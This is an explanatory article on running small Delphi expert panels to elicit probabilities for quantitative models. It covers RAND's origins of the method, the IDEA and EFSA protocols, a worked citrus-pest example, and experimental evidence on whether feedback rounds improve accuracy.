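# The Delphi method with small expert panels: eliciting probabilities, choosing panel size, and adjusting parameters after seeing results

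## What a small Delphi panel is and what its estimates are used for

The Delphi method is a way to get numerical estimates from a group of people, usually experts, about something that cannot be determined from the available data. Each panellist first answers alone. A facilitator, who runs the exercise and gives no estimates, then shows the panel a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and everybody answers again. After two or more rounds, the facilitator computes a statistic of the final answers, often the median, and reports it as the group's answer. A small panel has a handful of members, sometimes as few as three. Analysts then use the panel's estimates as inputs to a quantitative model.

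Analysts need such estimates whenever a model requires a value that no dataset supplies. For example, a model of a new drug's cost-effectiveness needs the probability that a patient moves from one stage of the disease to the next, but for a rare disease or a short trial, nobody has measured it. Using expert estimates in these cases is common. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to the body that appraises treatments for the English health service. Of these, 23 used some form of expert elicitation, which supplied 173 parameters. Only four of the appraisals gave specific detail on how the companies had obtained the figures.

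A study that leaves out experts still relies on judgement. Dalkey (1969) wrote in *The Delphi Method* that analysts usually ran such studies on whatever solid data they had and left the rest to a final step called interpretation of results, where they applied "insight" and "experience" with no stated standard. Elicitation, a structured way of getting people to state their uncertainty as numbers, moves that judgement to the start of the study, where others can inspect it.

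### Origins at RAND

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute set up to advise the US Air Force. The mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey ran the first exercise there in the early 1950s. They asked seven experts to act as a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold spread. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, roughly twofold. Because nobody could check the answer, the exercise is evidence that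 opinions converge, but not that they converge on the truth.

RAND kept the study secret for about a decade before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the first journal account of the method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The alternative for the bombing question would have been a very large computer model, but Linstone and Turoff (1975) point out in *The Delphi Method*, a handbook of Delphi applications, that subjective guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would have dominated its results too. People who elicit model inputs today still make much the same argument. A 1964 RAND study of long-range trends in science and technology took the method beyond defence, and Linstone and Turoff thought that 1,000 or more Delphi studies might have been done by 1974.

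### Three features and the troubles they were meant to cure

Dalkey defined the procedure by anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response. Each was a remedy for a problem that arises when a committee reaches an answer through discussion.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant individuals. In a meeting, the person who talks most tends to sway the group's opinion, but Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. Collecting estimates by written questionnaire or computer keeps a panelist's rank and way of speaking from influencing the others.

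Controlled feedback deals with what Dalkey called noise, the large part of any discussion that serves individual or group interests and only looks like work on the problem. In a classic Delphi, the panellists never talk to each other. The facilitator sends them the median and the quartiles, which bracket the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a sequence of four questionnaires in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half must defend or reconsider it. The facilitator summarises these defences for the panel, then does the same with the counter-arguments.

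The statistical group response deals with pressure to conform. A formula produces the group's answer, so no one has to give in for the exercise to end, and every panellist's final opinion counts towards the result. Dalkey also offered a small argument for the median. Suppose five panellists answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If the truth lies above 0.3, the median is nearer to it than the two lower answers. If the truth lies below 0.3, the median is nearer than the two higher ones. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. Dalkey rightly called this a very weak statement. A panel contains at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, and all five people may be far off.

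### Mini-Delphi and the IDEA protocol

A classic Delphi is slow, and Khodyakov, who directs RAND's online system for such panels, reports that panellists want to know something about each other and to resolve their differences directly. Modified versions of the method were developed in response to that wish.

The mini-Delphi is the simplest of them. The Uncertainty Project's *Mini-Delphi Method* describes it as a simplified Delphi for a smaller group, with two or three rounds, and also calls it estimate-talk-estimate. The panellists write down private estimates, discuss them openly, and then write down private estimates again. The mini-Delphi keeps the statistical group answer but drops controlled feedback, because panellists argue with each other directly. It is also only partly anonymous, since the estimates can stay secret but everyone knows who made each argument. *The Delphi method*,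 in the online forecasting textbook OTexts, warns that the loudest person may then sway the group, which Delphi was designed to prevent. Four colleagues who know each other's views can probably also guess who gave which estimate.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) structures that conversation. It began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Panellists look into the question and privately give a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. They then see a graph of everyone's estimates under codenames. A facilitator leads a discussion of contrasting answers and asks what could make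 the true value so high or so low. The panellists then make a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically, usually by a simple average. IDEA thus keeps Delphi's anonymous estimates and statistical answer but replaces written feedback with a graph and a guided discussion. The discussion is meant to clarify the question and bring out evidence that only some panellists had, not to produce agreement.

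In one of the guide's worked examples, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the panellists put it at 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the group mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, and taking the median would have given 0.5 or less without any discussion. Still, a facilitator who sees one answer so far from the rest has good reason to ask whether that panellist read the question as the others did.

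### Panels that seek agreement

Most advice on Delphi is for panels that seek consensus rather than estimate probabilities. Khodyakov and colleagues counted about 20,000 articles that use or discuss the method, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. Many medical Delphi panels write clinical guidelines or rank research priorities. Their panellists rate statements in repeated rounds until enough of them agree or they complete a preset number of rounds. Soares and colleagues found definitions of consensus ranging from 51% to 80% agreement.

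Seeking consensus makes sense for a guideline, since a recommendation that half the profession rejects is of little use, and whether to recommend a treatment is partly a question of values. A probability, however, concerns a fact that may later become known, and the model needs to account for disagreement about it. If two informed panellists still say 0.1 and 0.6 after hearing each other's reasons, pushing them towards 0.35 in further rounds makes the input look more certain than anyone has grounds to be. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, makes a related point about groupthink, which is that seeking consensus tends to produce an overconfident one. Applying a guideline panel's rule, such as "repeat until 75% agree", to a probability panel therefore does harm.

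*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) explains that the method makes no particular attempt at unanimity and that opinions normally still differ in the final round, although Dalkey and Helmer described their aim as a reliable "consensus". The European Food Safety Authority's version, probabilistic Delphi, likewise sets no threshold for agreement. It asks for distributions, fixes the number of rounds in advance and averages the final distributions. In a case described by Soares and colleagues, the panel was only three melanoma experts, who estimated what proportion of patients with one advanced form of the disease would develop certain metastases within a given time. They gave distributions individually, saw one another's anonymised judgements and reasons, and revised their own. The researchers then averaged the three distributions into one.

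### From the panel's answers to the model's output

The simplest model that uses such answers is a chain. Suppose an agency wants the probability that a foreign pest will establish itself in a country over the next ten years. The panel puts the chance that the pest arrives at 0.5, the chance that it gets past inspection if it arrives at 0.4, and the chance that it establishes itself if it gets past inspection at 0.3. The output is the product of these inputs:

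0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6%. The two "ifs" matter. A panellist who answers the third question with the whole story in mind, unlikely arrival included, counts the same doubt twice and drags the product down. Multiplication also passes every change on in full: double any one input and the output doubles.

Few panellists would defend exactly 0.5. Suppose they regard anything within 0.2 of each figure as equally likely, so that the first input lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.2 and 0.6, and the third between 0.1 and 0.5. Each input is now a distribution, so a single multiplication is no longer enough. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks a random value from each distribution, multiplies the three, stores the product and repeats. One pass might give 0.62 × 0.35 × 0.21, or about 0.046, and the next 0.44 × 0.52 × 0.38, or about 0.087. After ten thousand passes, the analyst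 sorts the products to see how they are distributed. The average is still 0.06, the median is a little over 0.05, and the middle 80% run from about 0.02 to 0.11. Products near the extremes of 0.006 and 0.21 require all three inputs to fall at the same end of their ranges, which almost never happens.

That last statement assumes that the computer draws each input independently. If a hardy pest is more likely both to slip through inspection and to establish itself, high values will tend to occur together and the true spread will be wider. O'Hagan calls eliciting such linked quantities a challenge for all the leading protocols. The computer uses the ten thousand draws to work out what the panel's beliefs imply. The draws add no evidence, so even a smooth curve will be wrong if those beliefs are wrong.

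The chain itself is also somebody's judgement. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that he liked the idea of using Delphi to supply inputs for simulation models, but he thought this was not enough, because where data are lacking, a formal model usually is too. A panel can also help build the model. Bayesian Intelligence (2016) used Delphi to elicit first the structure of a small tuberculosis model, meaning which factors affect which, and then its probabilities.

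Anyone relying on the 6%, or on the curve around it, will want to know whether such estimates are accurate. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which RAND itself published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and Dalkey's 1968 experiments had tested students on almanac questions. Readers will also want to know whether another equally qualified panel would repeat the estimates, which Dalkey thought should matter to an analyst much as reproducibility does to an experimenter. The estimates must also remain trustworthy when an analyst plots the output, finds it odd and changes the inputs. Raising the third step from 0.3 to 0.45 turns 6% into 9%, and in a small project the person who makes that change may well have sat on the panel.

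## Running the rounds, step by step

Suppose the agency from the pest example also wants to know how many infested shipments of potted citrus get past its inspectors in a year. It has most of the figures it needs, but nobody knows what share of the shipments carries the pest, so it asks five people to estimate that share. The steps below use this invented panel as an example.

Two sets of instructions cover most of what the agency has to do. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) describes a Delphi in which panellists answer questionnaires over several months and never meet. Hemming and colleagues wrote their IDEA guide for teams with less time and money. The two guides differ at several steps, and experiments seldom settle which is right. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) reviewed the common choices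 in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* and found that much of the advice rests on practice and intuition.

### Who does what

The exercise needs someone who is responsible for the decision, an analyst who designs the questions and processes the answers, a facilitator, and the panellists. Hemming and colleagues let one person fill several of the organisers' roles if there is no conflict of interest. Hanea and colleagues prefer an analyst and a facilitator who are neutral about the outcome. In their approach, a subject expert helps draft the questions but does not sit on the panel.

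Small projects often don't have a separate facilitator. Three analysts may build a model and estimate its inputs themselves, with one of them running the discussion. That person reads everybody's first answers before making a second estimate, decides which answers need defending, and knows which ones would produce an awkward result in the model. The record may look fine afterwards, even if the panellist who answered 40% spent ten minutes defending the figure and nobody questioned the panellist who answered 2%. A simple remedy is to borrow a colleague from another project for an afternoon. If nobody is available, the analyst acting as facilitator should at least submit a first estimate before opening the others', and should let someone else run the discussion whenever their own answer is one of the extremes.

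### A question that someone could check

A usable question specifies the place, the period, the unit and, at least in principle, a way to find the true answer. Without these details, five experts asked "How common is infestation?" can each interpret the question differently. The agency's draft reads: "Of every 100 shipments of potted citrus that reach our ports in 2027, how many will carry the pest on arrival?" Inspectors could find the answer by examining every plant in a random sample of shipments. Hemming and colleagues recommend counts out of 100 wherever possible, because people misread them less often than probabilities.

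The agency could have asked for the number of infested shipments that slip through, which is what it wants to know. It splits that number into parts instead:

shipments per year × share infested × share of infested shipments that inspectors miss

Customs records give the first factor, say 400. Trials with planted insects give the third, say 0.4. The panel only has to estimate the second. If its estimate is 8%, the result is 400 × 0.08 × 0.4, or about 13 shipments a year. Splitting the question helps when somebody knows one of the parts better than the whole, as customs does here. If the panellists would have to guess at all three factors, splitting triples their work for little gain.

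Assuming a value for one part of a question can serve the same purpose as splitting it. In its worked example, EFSA wants to know how far bacteria multiply in food between the border and the buyer. It tells the panellists to assume 100 bacteria per gram at the border and asks what the level will be on delivery, so nobody has to guess the initial contamination. It also specifies that the question concerns one randomly selected journey, and that delivery means the first place the food reaches without further processing. If panellists need another fact before they can answer, EFSA collects it in an earlier round.

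Other people should then look for ways to misread the draft. EFSA has three to five people who did not write the questionnaire complete it, time themselves and list any unexplained jargon. This catches many problems but not all. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes an email exercise in which 76 people estimated 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the wording, but two questions still proved ambiguous. The citrus question has a similar flaw, which none of the agency's reviewers notices.

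### The evidence file, the briefing and the practice question

An evidence file collects what the organisers already know, such as trade volumes, past interceptions, the pest's life cycle and studies of related species. Writing one takes enough skill that EFSA devoted two of its 12 recent training courses to it, according to *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024).

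Guidance differs on when to give panellists background information. EFSA provides it before they answer. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold it back until the discussion, because people tend to anchor, meaning their estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the reef exercise, panellists got past data at the start only if the data were public and the question made no sense without them.

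Whether to give panellists a shared evidence file before the first round depends on who they are. Port inspectors and entomologists bring their own evidence, and a file that opens with "last year's rate was 7%" would pull their estimates towards that figure and away from what they know. Five generalists would all find the same few reports anyway, so sending them the reports at the start saves time, but in that case whoever compiles the file has more influence on the result than any panellist. A reasonable compromise is to circulate definitions and raw sources before the first round and hold back earlier estimates of the same quantity until the discussion.

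The briefing takes about an hour. The facilitator explains why the agency needs expert judgement, how the rounds work and what will happen to the estimates. Panellists may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but they may not discuss the questions with each other until the first answers are in. EFSA adds that each person should give their own belief and not their team's position, which matters when colleagues estimate together.

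Everybody then practises on questions with known answers. One of EFSA's training questions asks for the minimum percentage of poultry consignments that European law requires inspectors to check physically. A trainee might answer that there is a 5% chance that the figure is below 10, an even chance that it is below 40, and a 5% chance that it is above 70. The true figure is 50, which falls within the trainee's range. A range of 5 to 90 would also have contained it, but would have given the analyst less information. Practice questions can come from the panel's own field or from unrelated subjects such as weather or sport. Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study that compares the two, and suggest using both.

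### The four-step question

The panellists now work alone. For each quantity they answer four questions, in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

People who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. Asking for the limits first makes panellists look for evidence that the value is low, and then for evidence that it is high, before they settle on a best guess. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage safe but useless answers such as 0% to 100%. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the panellist thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe about a range they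 have just given.

In the last step, experts rate their confidence in the range they have given, because people are bad at producing a range for a confidence level set in advance. Haran's dissertation cites research in which ranges that people had called 90% certain contained the right answer only about half the time. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) let people give a range first and rate it afterwards. Across three studies, each with 21 to 34 health experts or biologists, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier work. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step question beat a version with a preset confidence level. The estimated advantage was 0.61 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so it could be almost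 nothing. The extra step is still worth including because it takes only a few seconds.

The format doesn't define "best guess", so a panellist may give the most likely value, the middle value or the average. EFSA's questionnaire avoids this by asking for limits, then for a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then for the two quartiles. An analyst can turn those answers into a distribution with fewer assumptions, but many experts find quartiles hard to think about, particularly when filling in a form at home with nobody to ask.

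For a single event, IDEA drops the fourth step, the confidence rating, and asks only for the lowest, highest and best figure. A question such as "Will this pest establish itself here before 2037?" has a yes or no answer, so the panellist's best guess is already a probability, and a confidence rating would be the probability of a probability. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for the limits because thinking about them should improve the best guess, an idea they call sensible but insufficiently tested. They would put only the best guess into the model. An analyst who prefers to draw a curve through the limits, as in the earlier Monte Carlo example, has to explain what the limits of a one-off probability mean.

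Experts should also give a reason for every answer. With a small panel, the form should always include a box for reasons, and the facilitator should return any that explain nothing. In EFSA's worked example, four imaginary experts explain their figures with remarks such as "I guess" and "As above". After receiving these remarks as feedback, they repeat all their first-round answers unchanged, as one would expect, since the remarks give them no new information. EFSA acknowledges that the reasoning in the example is limited and asks for full explanations in real exercises.

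### Putting the ranges on one scale

One panellist is 60% sure of a range and another is 90% sure, so the two ranges are not comparable as they stand. The analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80%. With L for the lowest value, U for the highest, B for the best guess and C for the stated confidence in per cent, the formulas are:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × 80 / C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × 80 / C

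Suppose a panellist's best guess is 10%, with a range of 5% to 25% and a confidence of 60%. Rescaling the range to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower distance grows from 5 points to 6.7, so the lower limit falls to 3.3%. The upper distance grows from 15 points to 20, so the upper limit rises to 30%. The best guess stays at 10%. If the panellist had been 90% confident, the range would shrink by a ninth.

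The formula can produce impossible values. A best guess of 5% with a range of 1% to 12% and a confidence of 60% gives a lower limit of −0.3%, which the analyst cuts off at zero. The formula is also only approximate. It is exact if the panellist's belief is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, but most people think values near their best guess are likelier than values far away. If beliefs follow a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence takes a factor of about 1.5, and the earlier example would end up at roughly 2.4% to 33%. Hemming and colleagues accept the cruder version because its main purpose is to let panellists compare ranges during the discussion, and in their experience more sophisticated methods make little difference. They tell panellists to correct the rescaled range in the second round if it misstates what they believe. Without this instruction, which is easy to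 forget, the analyst attributes ranges to panellists that they never agreed to.

### Reading the first answers

Before showing the answers to anyone, the analyst checks them for slips, such as a highest value in the box for the lowest, tonnes instead of kilograms, or 0.08 entered as a percentage by someone who meant 8%. The analyst asks the panellist about each suspected slip rather than correcting it silently, because an odd number may be a real opinion. Some slips go unnoticed until the discussion. On the reef's starfish question, one panellist answered 60, realised the mistake after seeing the group's answers, and changed the figure to 0.6.

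The citrus panel's answers have no slips of this kind. The facilitator displays them under codenames:

| Codename | Best guess | Range given | Confidence | Range at 80% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2% | 1–5% | 80% | 1–5% | Growers spray before export |
| Birch | 5% | 1–12% | 60% | 0–14.3% | Few interceptions last year |
| Cedar | 8% | 4–15% | 70% | 3.4–16% | Rate for a related pest |
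| Elm | 10% | 5–25% | 60% | 3.3–30% | Inspectors overlook larvae |
| Oak | 40% | 30–60% | 90% | 31.1–57.8% | Records from one port |

The median is 8%. A classic Delphi would send out only the median and the quartiles, which for five people are the second and fourth answers, 5% and 10%. This would put pressure on Oak by showing that everybody else disagrees, without explaining why, and the others would never hear about the port. Summaries make sense for a panel of fifty, because nobody could take in that many individual answers, but a panel of five can look at all the answers and reasons.

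It is less clear whether to attach names to the estimates. Names let panellists give more weight to the person who has worked at the port, and nobody has to guess who gave which estimate. But names also bring back the deference to rank that anonymity was meant to remove, and they make it embarrassing to change an estimate. A workable compromise is to use codenames for the numbers and discuss the reasons openly. If a panellist's favourite argument would identify them, the facilitator can reword the reasons and list them separately from the numbers. If a panellist has a commercial interest in the answer, EFSA lets the facilitator label the response to show this, but not leave it out.

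Oak's row is worth checking before the discussion begins, because its range doesn't overlap with anyone else's and Oak is the most confident person on the panel. When confident panelists give separate ranges, it more often means that they answered two different questions, although five people who understood a question the same way can disagree this much.

### The discussion

The facilitator should start by asking the whole panel what would have to be true for the share to be as low as 2%, and then what could make it as high as 40%. This gives both extremes the same scrutiny and lets people argue for a possibility without saying they believe it. Asking Oak to explain first would single out Oak's answer as the problem.

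On the citrus panel, the second of these questions reveals that the port's records count a shipment as carrying the pest if inspectors find any trace of it, including dead larvae and empty egg cases. Oak read the question the same way. The other four had only live insects in mind. The facilitator rewrites the question to say "at least one live larva" and reads it back to everyone. Oak then works out that about six in ten of the port's positive shipments had live larvae, which would lower the 40% to 24%. Elm objects that this port mostly serves one region with an outbreak. Oak agrees, but thinks the outbreak is spreading. Ash and Birch had not heard of the outbreak.

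The discussion has uncovered both a misreading and a piece of evidence, and the facilitator should treat them separately. If the panel had treated the 40% as only a mistake, it would have overlooked the news about the outbreak.

A live meeting is the quickest way to get this far because people can clear up misunderstandings in a minute and ask follow-up questions. Hemming and colleagues also find that workshops make participants more willing to accept the outcome. Written discussion is cheaper, suits people in different time zones and prevents people from talking over each other. The reef panellists sent comments to the facilitator, who compiled them and emailed them to the group every day for ten days. However, with written discussion, busy people stop taking part and some arguments are left unfinished.

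The main danger of meeting live is that one person dominates, which can produce close agreement that looks like success. Suppose Elm runs the inspection service, speaks first and says that anyone who knows the trade would put the figure at about 10%. The second answers might then be 9, 10, 10, 10 and 12%, a far tighter set than the citrus panel actually reached. The problem would be visible in the written reasons, because four people would have moved towards one figure without being able to point to anything new. To prevent this, the facilitator can read out the written reasons before opening the floor, call on the most senior person last, and ask the panel to discuss evidence but not their own numbers. Hanea and colleagues could find no study of how much a skilled facilitator helps, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

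### The second answers and when to stop

Each panellist now answers all four steps again, alone, and notes what prompted any change. No one has to move. The citrus panel's best guesses become:

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Oak | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 40% | 8% | 38 points |
| Second round | 3% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 8% | 22 points |

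The spread has narrowed by 16 points, and Oak accounts for 15 of them. Most of the narrowing came from rewording the question, so the panel knows little more about citrus than before, and the agency would be wrong to present the narrower spread as growing certainty. The median has not changed, but the mean has dropped from 13% to 10.4%, so the model's output depends on which one the analyst uses. Oak's 25% stays in the results. Hemming and colleagues trim an answer only when it is clearly impossible, and they publish the individual second-round estimates next to the group's figure.

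Small changes like these are normal. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds of the reef exercise, 45 changed at least one estimate, but the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses and seven of 13 ranges. A facilitator who expects everyone to revise their estimates will be tempted to pressure them. Most, though not all, of the evidence suggests that revisions make estimates more accurate.

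Participants may also drop out between rounds. The reef exercise lost 18 of its 76 this way, mostly because they had taken on too much. Hemming and colleagues excluded them from the final figures and found that including their first-round answers made the groups slightly less accurate. In a panel of five, one departure is enough to shift the result. The citrus median would be 7% without Oak and 9% without Ash.

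Then somebody has to decide whether to run another round. EFSA advises repeating the question until answers stop changing, but also warns that panellists lose commitment after about three rounds. These recommendations can conflict, and a stopping rule has to specify exactly what must stop changing. The citrus panel has finished if the rule is to stop when the median moves by less than one point, but it needs a third round if the rule is to stop when nobody changes their answer, because Ash, Birch and Oak all changed theirs. Other panels continue until their members agree, a rule better suited to developing guidelines. Hanea and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to show that any of these variants gives more reliable results.

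For a small panel, a fixed number of rounds is the safest choice. Two are usually enough, with a third only for questions whose wording or evidence changed after the second round. The organisers should write this rule down before the first round so that they can't look at the answers and keep adding rounds until the number looks right. If the answers settle into two separate camps, averaging them gives a figure that nobody believes. EFSA then requires either another round or a return to the people who commissioned the estimate. The camps may hold different theories of how the pest spreads, in which case the model needs to change before the input does.

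Finally, the analyst sends each panellist their own second-round answers and the group result, and asks them to confirm both. The record should include every round's questionnaire, any wording changes, and the raw answers and reasons. Hemming and Burgman's *Who to Trust?* points to free templates for the paperwork and to code that cleans the data and draws the feedback graphs.

### Time, workload and fatigue

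EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each round. Writing the questionnaire takes one or two weeks and the pilot another. Panellists then have two to four weeks to answer, and collecting and analysing the answers takes up most of the remainder. Two rounds therefore take two and a half to five months. The reef exercise was faster, at five weeks. It opened with a teleconference on 1 March 2016, and panellists had two weeks to give their first answers. Feedback went out on 18 March, and the exercise closed on 4 April. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could have replaced the five weeks. Preparation takes additional time, which the IDEA guide puts at two weeks to four months, depending mostly on how clear the organisers are about what they want to ask.

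A mini-Delphi among five colleagues fits into a day. Each question takes ten minutes for the first estimates, ten for discussion and three for the second estimates, so 12 questions take a little over four and a half hours. The briefing adds another hour. The organisers will spend several times as long preparing the questions and the evidence file, work that teams in a hurry tend to skip.

Limiting the number of questions is hard, because a model may have 60 parameters and organisers want to make full use of the five experts they have gathered. Each four-step question requires four numbers and a reason in each of two rounds, so 20 questions mean 160 numbers from every panellist. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Others report managing many more, but no study has measured how this affects the quality of the answers. Tired panellists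 are fairly easy to spot, because towards the end of the form their best guesses are all multiples of ten, every range is the best guess plus or minus the same amount, confidence is always 80%, and the box for reasons is empty.

If there are too many questions, the organisers can spread them over several weeks or divide them among several panels. They can also run the model with rough ranges beforehand and drop the inputs that barely affect the output from the questionnaire. Someone who will not be estimating should do this trial run, because they will see a version of the result. The plot of the results should stay out of the evidence file.

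## Whether feedback and discussion make the estimates more accurate

An agency could stop after the first round and average the private answers. Feedback, discussion and a second round roughly double the panellists' work, so they need to produce a more accurate estimate than that average. Beating a typical panellist's first guess is too easy a test, because the first-round average usually does that too. In most of the experiments, a second round improved the group's estimate somewhat more often than it worsened it. The gains were small, however, and few of the studies can show whether people learned from each other or improved simply by thinking about the question again.

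### Students and almanac questions

Dalkey ran a large test at RAND in 1968. His team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures listed in an almanac, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. Each group had 11 to 30 members. After the first round, the students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers and estimated again.

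Across 220 questions, the second median was closer to the truth than the first on 89, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it therefore became more accurate 64% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck, and none of the 11 groups had more medians get worse than improve. But a group that skipped the second round would have done as well or better on 131 questions, and Dalkey himself found the size of the improvement unimpressive.

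He also compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by completing four rounds of questionnaires in separate cubicles. The discussions followed a sensible procedure in which a randomly chosen leader had the group list what it knew, work out several routes to an answer and then look for a consensus. The anonymous median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the consensus was closer on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

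In a second experiment, 23 students estimated privately, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes and made a final private estimate. The feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell, whose students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups did better on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked did better on two. Campbell then had everyone meet face to face. Discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse in the groups that had used Delphi, but improved six of nine in the others. Dalkey concluded that discussion degrades estimates more often than not. With counts this low, the evidence better supports his more cautious statement that discussion showed no advantage over a statistical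 summary.

In another of his experiments, students whose answers fell outside the middle half had to write down why, and the whole group read a summary of these reasons before the third round. They did no better than a control group that saw only numbers. In the cubicle experiment, which also used written reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. However, a student's reasons for a guess about African telephones may not contain much that the other students don't know, while an inspector who has read one port's records can tell a panel more that is new to it.

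### Why convergence is not accuracy

To explain the improvement, Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. If the swingers then move towards the middle of the group, the group's average shifts towards the holdouts, and so usually towards the truth. This can happen without anyone learning more about the question, as long as the people with the worst answers are the most willing to change them.

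This accounted for only part of the gain. Students equally far from the median moved further if their first answers were further from the truth, so some of them must have drawn on knowledge they had not used the first time. But distance from the median had a much stronger effect than distance from the truth.

The citrus panel shows how much a group can converge without getting anywhere. Suppose that the true share is 20%, and that everybody, having seen the first-round mean of 13%, moves halfway towards it:

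| | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Oak | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| After moving halfway to the mean | 7.5% | 9% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 26.5% | 13% |
| First error, in points | 18 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Second error, in points | 12.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

All five panellists have become more accurate, and the panel's answer is exactly as wrong as before. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

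average squared error of the panellists = squared error of their mean + variance of their answers

If panellists move their estimates towards the group mean and the mean stays the same, the variance falls. Their average squared error then falls too, even if the feedback contained no information about the subject. Individual improvement alone is therefore not evidence of learning, and a study also needs to measure the accuracy of the group's estimate.

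Convergence can also make the group's answer worse. If the panellists move halfway towards the median of 8% instead, their mean drops from 13% to 10.5%, and its error grows from 7 points to 9.5, even though four of the five end up at least as close to the truth as before. An analyst who feeds back medians and then averages the final answers runs this risk whenever the truth is on the same side of the median as the one extreme estimate.

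Feedback also makes the spread of the answers misleading. In the first round of the RAND experiments, groups that agreed more closely also tended to be more accurate. After feedback, the spread had shrunk by more than the errors, and Dalkey wrote that "too much convergence has occurred". So an analyst who uses the distance between second-round best guesses to measure uncertainty will get a distribution that is too narrow. The first-round spread is a better guide, unless it came from panelists misreading the question.

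### Forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef

The reef exercise was closer to real elicitation than Dalkey's experiments were. Its participants were mostly ecologists and other specialists, the questions concerned measurements not yet taken, and the panellists discussed reasons as well as numbers. Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups. Fifty-eight completed both rounds, leaving five to nine people in each group. The agencies later supplied true values for 13 of the 14 questions. The question about turtle strandings was dropped because the way of counting them had changed.

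To put starfish densities and water temperatures on one scale, the researchers set the lowest best guess that anyone gave to a question at 0 and the highest at 1. They then took the logarithm of (1 + the true value) divided by (1 + the guess), ignored its sign, and averaged over the questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is about 0.31. A drawback is that one wild answer, such as the mistaken 60 for starfish density, stretches the scale so much that ordinary errors on the same question barely affect the score.

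The typical participant scored 0.042 in the first round, while the typical group average scored 0.031. After the discussion, the groups improved to 0.027. So most of a group's advantage over a single participant came from averaging the first answers, which took an analyst a few minutes. The ten days of email discussion improved the score by about a third as much as averaging did.

Six of the eight groups became more accurate in the second round and two became slightly less so. The improvement is less clear on individual questions. When individuals changed a best guess, a median of 67% of their changes were improvements. When a group's average changed, the median was 52%, with a margin of error from 44% to 60%, so the averages may have been no more likely to improve than to worsen. Most groups still became more accurate overall because their gains tended to be larger than their losses. Correcting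 a few misread questions can produce that pattern, and some of the largest improvements on the starfish question came from such corrections.

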